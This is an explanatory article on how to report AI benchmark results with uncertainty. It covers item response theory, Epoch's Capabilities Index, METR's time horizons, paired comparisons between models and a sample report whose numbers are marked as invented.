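Von Davier and colleagues note that a coach and a player have different perspectives. A coach picking a whole team after seeing 10 throws from each player should favour School B, because its players will do better on average. But an individual player wants a result that reflects their own throws, and some School A players are as good as those from School B.

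The surveys follow the coach's approach because they report only on groups. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP, says that this survey of what American pupils know is not designed to report individual scores. PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, doesn't grade individual pupils either. Each pupil answers only part of the test. In an example from von Davier and colleagues, 270 minutes of questions are split into six blocks, and each pupil takes two.

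With so few answers, ordinary estimates distort the results for groups. If we ignored the schools and pulled every free-throw player toward the overall average of 60%, the 20-point gap between the schools would shrink to about 9 points after 10 throws. Including the school in the statistical model prevents this. NCES's *Using Population-Structure Model Parameters to Create Plausible Values* describes how NAEP also makes twenty random draws for each pupil from the range of abilities that fit the pupil's answers and background. These draws, called plausible values, preserve the uncertainty about each pupil, so analysts can estimate both the average and the spread of a group.

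The draws are not scores for the pupil. Von Davier and colleagues warn that averaging them before an analysis gives biased results for groups.

The group model also has to include the groups that people want to compare. NCES's *Procedures for Estimating Group Scale Score Statistics and Their Standard Errors* warns that analyses of variables left out of the model may be biased. The AI leaderboard would have the same problem. Hardy and colleagues' main regression has no term for the base family, so the adjusted estimates would probably understate the differences between base families.

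AI leaderboards need such adjustments less than these surveys do. A model can answer every item, so an operator who wants a more precise estimate can usually collect more answers instead of relying on the model's background. Adjusting for the group makes sense for studying how ability varies with size or tuning, but in a public ranking of individual models it lowers a good small model's estimate because other small models are weak.

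### Which interval supports which claim?

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 items correctly, and every item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. We can report an interval for its accuracy, for its ability, or for its ability adjusted for its group. For the adjusted versions, assume that abilities within a group have a standard deviation of 0.5:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval | Claim it supports |
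|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% to 70% | How often the model would succeed on similar items |
| Ability from the answers alone | 0.41 | 0.01 to 0.81 | How it compares with models that took other items on the same scale |
| Ability adjusted for a group with average −0.5 | 0.28 | −0.09 to 0.65 | The best guess from its answers and its group |
| Ability adjusted for a group with average 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.12 to 0.86 | The same, for a model from a stronger group |

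The adjusted intervals are slightly narrower because they use information about other models. They also differ between the two groups even though the answers are identical, so they can't support a claim that "this model showed more ability on the test." For a claim about the groups, such as how much ability rises with size, the regression coefficient and its interval are more suitable than a list of adjusted scores.

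Adjusted scores also create a risk of double counting. A buyer who sees 0.28 for a small model may not realise that the operator has already adjusted for its size. If the buyer makes the same adjustment again, the estimate falls to 0.17. If the operator instead publishes the estimate based on the answers alone, with the model's size beside it, readers can make the adjustment once if their decision calls for it.

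## Who reports latent estimates today, and what should a report contain?

Two widely used measures of AI progress are already latent estimates with intervals. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete. The two measures' intervals cover different sources of error.

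### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks often become too easy within months, so old and new models rarely take the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put them on one scale with this formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of an item. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two. The first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about seven scores per model.

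Epoch AI's index has arbitrary units, set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model needs about 13 more points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

Using benchmark averages lets Epoch include results that others have published. But the averages don't show which items a model solved, so the index can't use paired comparisons between models. Outsiders can't add these comparisons either, because Epoch releases only the averages, as *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) points out.

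Averages also affect how much each benchmark counts. Ho and colleagues chose the values that minimised the squared errors across all scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Each benchmark average therefore counts as one score, whether it covers 50 items or 10,000. Splitting a benchmark in half and entering both halves would make it count twice without adding any new answers. The current version estimates how noisy each benchmark is and can give noisy ones less influence, but it would still treat the two halves as separate evidence.

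### What the index's interval covers

Ho and colleagues made the first error bars on this scale by moving one model's capability until the total fitting error rose by 5%. These bars show how sensitive the fit is, but they are not confidence intervals and don't show how likely they are to contain the true value. Epoch later used bootstrap intervals, then switched to a Bayesian method in November 2026. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says Epoch made the change to better justify its uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly.

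The Bayesian method produces a probability distribution for each model's capability. Epoch publishes the distribution's mean and a 90% credible interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the distribution. The method assumes that scores on a benchmark scatter around their expected value μ with a standard deviation of 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where σ measures the benchmark's noise.

We can use this to estimate how much one benchmark reveals. A one-point rise in capability raises the expected score by about αμ(1 − μ), so the standard error of capability from a single benchmark is roughly

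2σ / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

With a σ of 0.1, which is the centre of Epoch's starting assumptions, this gives the following standard errors in index points:

| Expected score | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 4.4 | 11.5 |

If a model scored 50% on each of six benchmarks like ARC-AGI, the standard error would fall to about 0.8, assuming the benchmarks' errors were independent and we knew their difficulties and slopes. Splitting each benchmark in half would appear to reduce it to 0.55. Scores near the ceiling provide much less information, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

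The method also can't handle scores of exactly 100%, so Epoch changes them to 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises the index's dependence on this choice. The choice matters because a score s enters the calculation through log(s / (1 − s)), which is 6.9 for 99.9% but only 4.6 for 99%. For a model expected to score 95%, with a σ of 0.1, using 99.9% pulls the capability estimate up about three times as strongly as using 99%.

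Epoch fixes its two reference models at 130 and 150, so their scores have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a position relative to them. Suppose the true distance between the reference models is uncertain by 5%. A model at 174, 24 points above GPT-5's 150, then has an uncertainty of 1.2 points from this source alone. But a two-point gap between two such models is uncertain by only 0.1 points, because their scores move together. Two intervals can therefore overlap a lot even when one model is very probably ahead.

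Reporting the probability that one model is ahead avoids this problem. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. On a bell curve, the first probability corresponds to a lead of about 0.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a difference, and the second to a lead of about 2.3.

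The same newsletter gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an earlier Epoch score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. The new method and new benchmark results may both have contributed to the rise. Because Epoch fits all models together, a model's score can change even when its own data stay the same. Anyone who quotes a score should therefore give its date.

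A small change in a model's index score can move it many places in the ranking. On Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page, that model scores 155 and ranks 44th among 242 models, tied with eight others. A model scoring 153 ranks 55th, and one scoring 151 ranks 65th. Scoring GPT-5.2 four points too low would thus lower its rank by about 21 places.

### A tie on the index and a 17-point gap at work

Epoch also tests models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It grades the results by the standards it applies to human work. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

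Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index, but their scores differed when Epoch tested six models on work tasks in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

We can convert the gap into index points to judge whether an interval on the index could have prepared readers for it. The difference between 65% and 82% corresponds to about 4 points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and about 11 on one as shallow as WeirdML. Readers could have seen from an interval several points wide that one model might be 4 points ahead, though not which one. They would have had little reason to expect a lead of 11.

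However, the two models may be equally capable in general, because scores on a single benchmark vary even among models with the same index value. With a σ of 0.1 and an expected score of about 73%, each model's score has a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The difference between the scores of two tied models then has a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so a gap of at least 17 points would occur about once in six comparisons.

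Epoch's statistical model therefore allows for such gaps, but the interval on the index doesn't show them. That interval describes uncertainty about a model's general level. Someone buying a model for one kind of work needs a predicted range for that work, which Epoch could also publish. This range would be much wider, and adding benchmarks of other kinds would not narrow it much.

Separate scores for each field can also help. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Epoch AI puts these field scores on the general scale, so Fable 5.1's 167 means it did as well on software benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general score of 167.

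The November result doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, though it rates the model poorly on software engineering. Luck may also account for part of the 17-point gap. Grading by hand is expensive, so such task sets tend to be small, and the gap needs its own interval.

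### METR's time horizons

The time horizon has units that are easier to understand. To calculate it, METR (2026) uses about 230 tasks that would take a skilled person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. The chance that a model completes a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is the slope. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

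METR's method is also close to item response theory, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it rather than by how many AI models solve it. METR also fits each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the estimates for the others.

METR gets an interval by repeatedly drawing from about 80 families of similar tasks, then from the tasks within each family, then from the model's attempts at each task. The intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction and can be much wider near the limit of the test. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is an extrapolation, because no task is longer than 30 hours.

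These intervals are a poor guide to whether one model beats another. METR draws the tasks independently for each model, so the published intervals don't show how much of the error would cancel in a paired comparison.

METR also examined choices that it could reasonably have made differently:

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Fit other curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
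| Leave out public tasks | From 12 to about 7 hours for Opus 4.6 |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but possibly 0% to 60% |

The drop from leaving out public tasks is mostly due to a few research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

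In another test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallow, and a shallow curve stays above 50% up to longer task lengths. Without those failures, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon almost doubled.

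METR found that reasonable alternatives generally give results inside its intervals, which are very wide. But most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon of recent models, and an interval for random error doesn't show that. The interval also leaves out errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' own estimates are within a factor of four.

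Tasks of equal length can also differ in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the data and argues that METR's horizons apply to a task of typical difficulty for its length. Accounting for the variation in difficulty lowers the horizons, because hard tasks reduce a horizon more than easy tasks raise it. The critique estimates that the 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten, but that this error would shift forecasts by no more than about a year.

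### Agreement about order and agreement about distance

Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. On their original capability scale, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a factor of about two in time horizon. METR's intervals are often at least that wide, so its time horizons couldn't reliably rank those ten models.

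Messier combines 923,158 records of AI agents from 30 benchmarks and keeps the result of each task. Krsteski and colleagues used it to derive capability scores, and the resulting ranking has a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. If the disagreement is spread evenly, the two rankings order about 18% of model pairs differently. The two scales share some benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, so errors in those benchmarks could make the scales agree more than they should.

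Even when rankings agree almost perfectly, the distances between models remain uncertain. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast the price of AI falls at constant quality, using a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. Zhu then removed six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models, because their results suggested contamination.

The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But under a common correction for measurement error, the estimated yearly fall in the logarithm of price shrank by 0.40, which is large compared with Zhu's main estimate of 0.51 (a fall of about 40% a year). Under the main method, it shrank by 0.17, with an interval that included zero. The price index depends on the distances between models, so a scale that ranks them well can still give the wrong rate of price decline.

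Epoch describes its scale as linear, meaning a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but models' benchmark answers alone can't establish this. A claim that the pace of progress has doubled therefore needs to be checked by refitting the scale with some benchmarks left out, as Zhu's analysis suggests.

Each model also needs its own standard error, because some models in Zhu's data have far more scores than others. The average is about six. Zhu estimates that scores scatter around the fitted curve with a standard deviation of 0.449 on a logarithmic scale. For benchmarks with a slope of 1, this implies a standard error of 0.22 for a model with four scores and 0.09 for one with 25. A single margin of error for the whole table would be too narrow for the first model and too wide for the second.

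An analyst who uses capability estimates in further calculations needs more than a standard error. Zhu drew plausible values for each model, as educational surveys do for pupils, but did not account for price when drawing them. As a result, the estimated link between price and capability shrank to 61% of its proper size.

### Arenas, developers and government bodies

Vote-based arenas have published ranges of ranks for some time. Those ranges shrink as votes accumulate, but they apply only to the people who vote and the questions they ask. Readers can also ignore them. Improvado, a marketing-software company, notes that LMArena's agent leaderboard put Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, in first place, even though the two models' error bars overlapped.

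Developers use latent scales internally. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of public notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. The resulting scores can't be compared directly with the public ones because few results connect the two sets of benchmarks. A developer that reports an index value should therefore state which version of the index produced it.

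Official guidance so far explains methods but does not prescribe a scale. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed test from accuracy on similar questions, and the same distinction applies to latent scales. METR resamples task families to estimate uncertainty about performance on similar tasks, so its interval would be wider than necessary for a claim about only the 230 tasks tested.

Staff at the British government's AI Security Institute helped write *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which recommends that developers and evaluators adopt the method. The paper also gives reason to be careful with single scores. On eight safety benchmarks, one factor explained only 47% of the variance in models' abilities, while three explained 77%. Success on tests of refusing harmful requests had correlations of around −0.7 with success on tests of answering harmless ones, so a single safety score would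 hide the trade-off between them.

### A report on two close models

The report below compares two imaginary models, and all its numbers are invented. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Object measured | Models A and B, with dated versions, in the same scaffold and with the same limits on time and text |
| Population and items | 1,000 tasks drawn at random from 250 software projects and eight kinds of work, with one attempt per model |
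| Marking | A task counts only if all its tests pass; staff checked 100 failures and overturned two |
| Raw scores | A 64.0% (60.3 to 67.7), B 61.0% (57.2 to 64.8) |
| Paired difference | 3.0 points (−0.5 to 6.5) |
| Latent estimates | A 0.70 (0.53 to 0.87), B 0.55 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Difference in latent estimates | 0.15 (−0.03 to 0.33) |
| Probability that A is better on similar tasks | 95% |
| Probability that A is better on a new kind of software work | 67% |
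| Rank among 12 models | A 1–3, B 1–4 |
| Adjusted for | Tasks that come from the same project |
| Not adjusted for | Size, developer or tuning |
| Variants tested | One of each model |
| Not covered | Other scaffolds, and faulty tests that the staff missed |

A alone solved 120 tasks and B alone solved 90. The paired formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the difference, and we assume that allowing for related tasks raises it to 1.8. A's lead is then 1.67 standard errors. If the error follows a bell curve and we had no earlier reason to favour either model, the probability that A is better is 95%.

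The 95% interval for the difference still includes zero because it leaves out 2.5% at each end, while the probability leaves out 5%, all at one end. A reader with only the two raw intervals would have to treat the scores as independent and would get a probability of 87%.

The latent estimates add almost nothing to this comparison. The report includes them so that later models tested on a partly different set of tasks can be compared with these. For this, the operator also has to publish each task's difficulty and discrimination and say which models were used to estimate them.

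The probability of 67% answers a different question. Suppose the true gap between A and B varies across kinds of work with a standard deviation of 6 points. For a new kind, we have to combine that variation with the uncertainty about the average gap, which comes from having only eight kinds of work and a limited number of tasks:

√(6² + 6²/8 + 1.8²) = 6.6 points

A's lead of 3.0 points is less than half of this, so B would do better about one time in three. A company with exactly this kind of repair work could reasonably choose A unless B were cheaper, but a company with other work should try both.

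The rank intervals account for readers choosing a model after seeing the table. If the developer of A had tested ten variants and submitted the best one, the report would also need to disclose this and correct the score, or include a new score for the chosen variant from new tasks.
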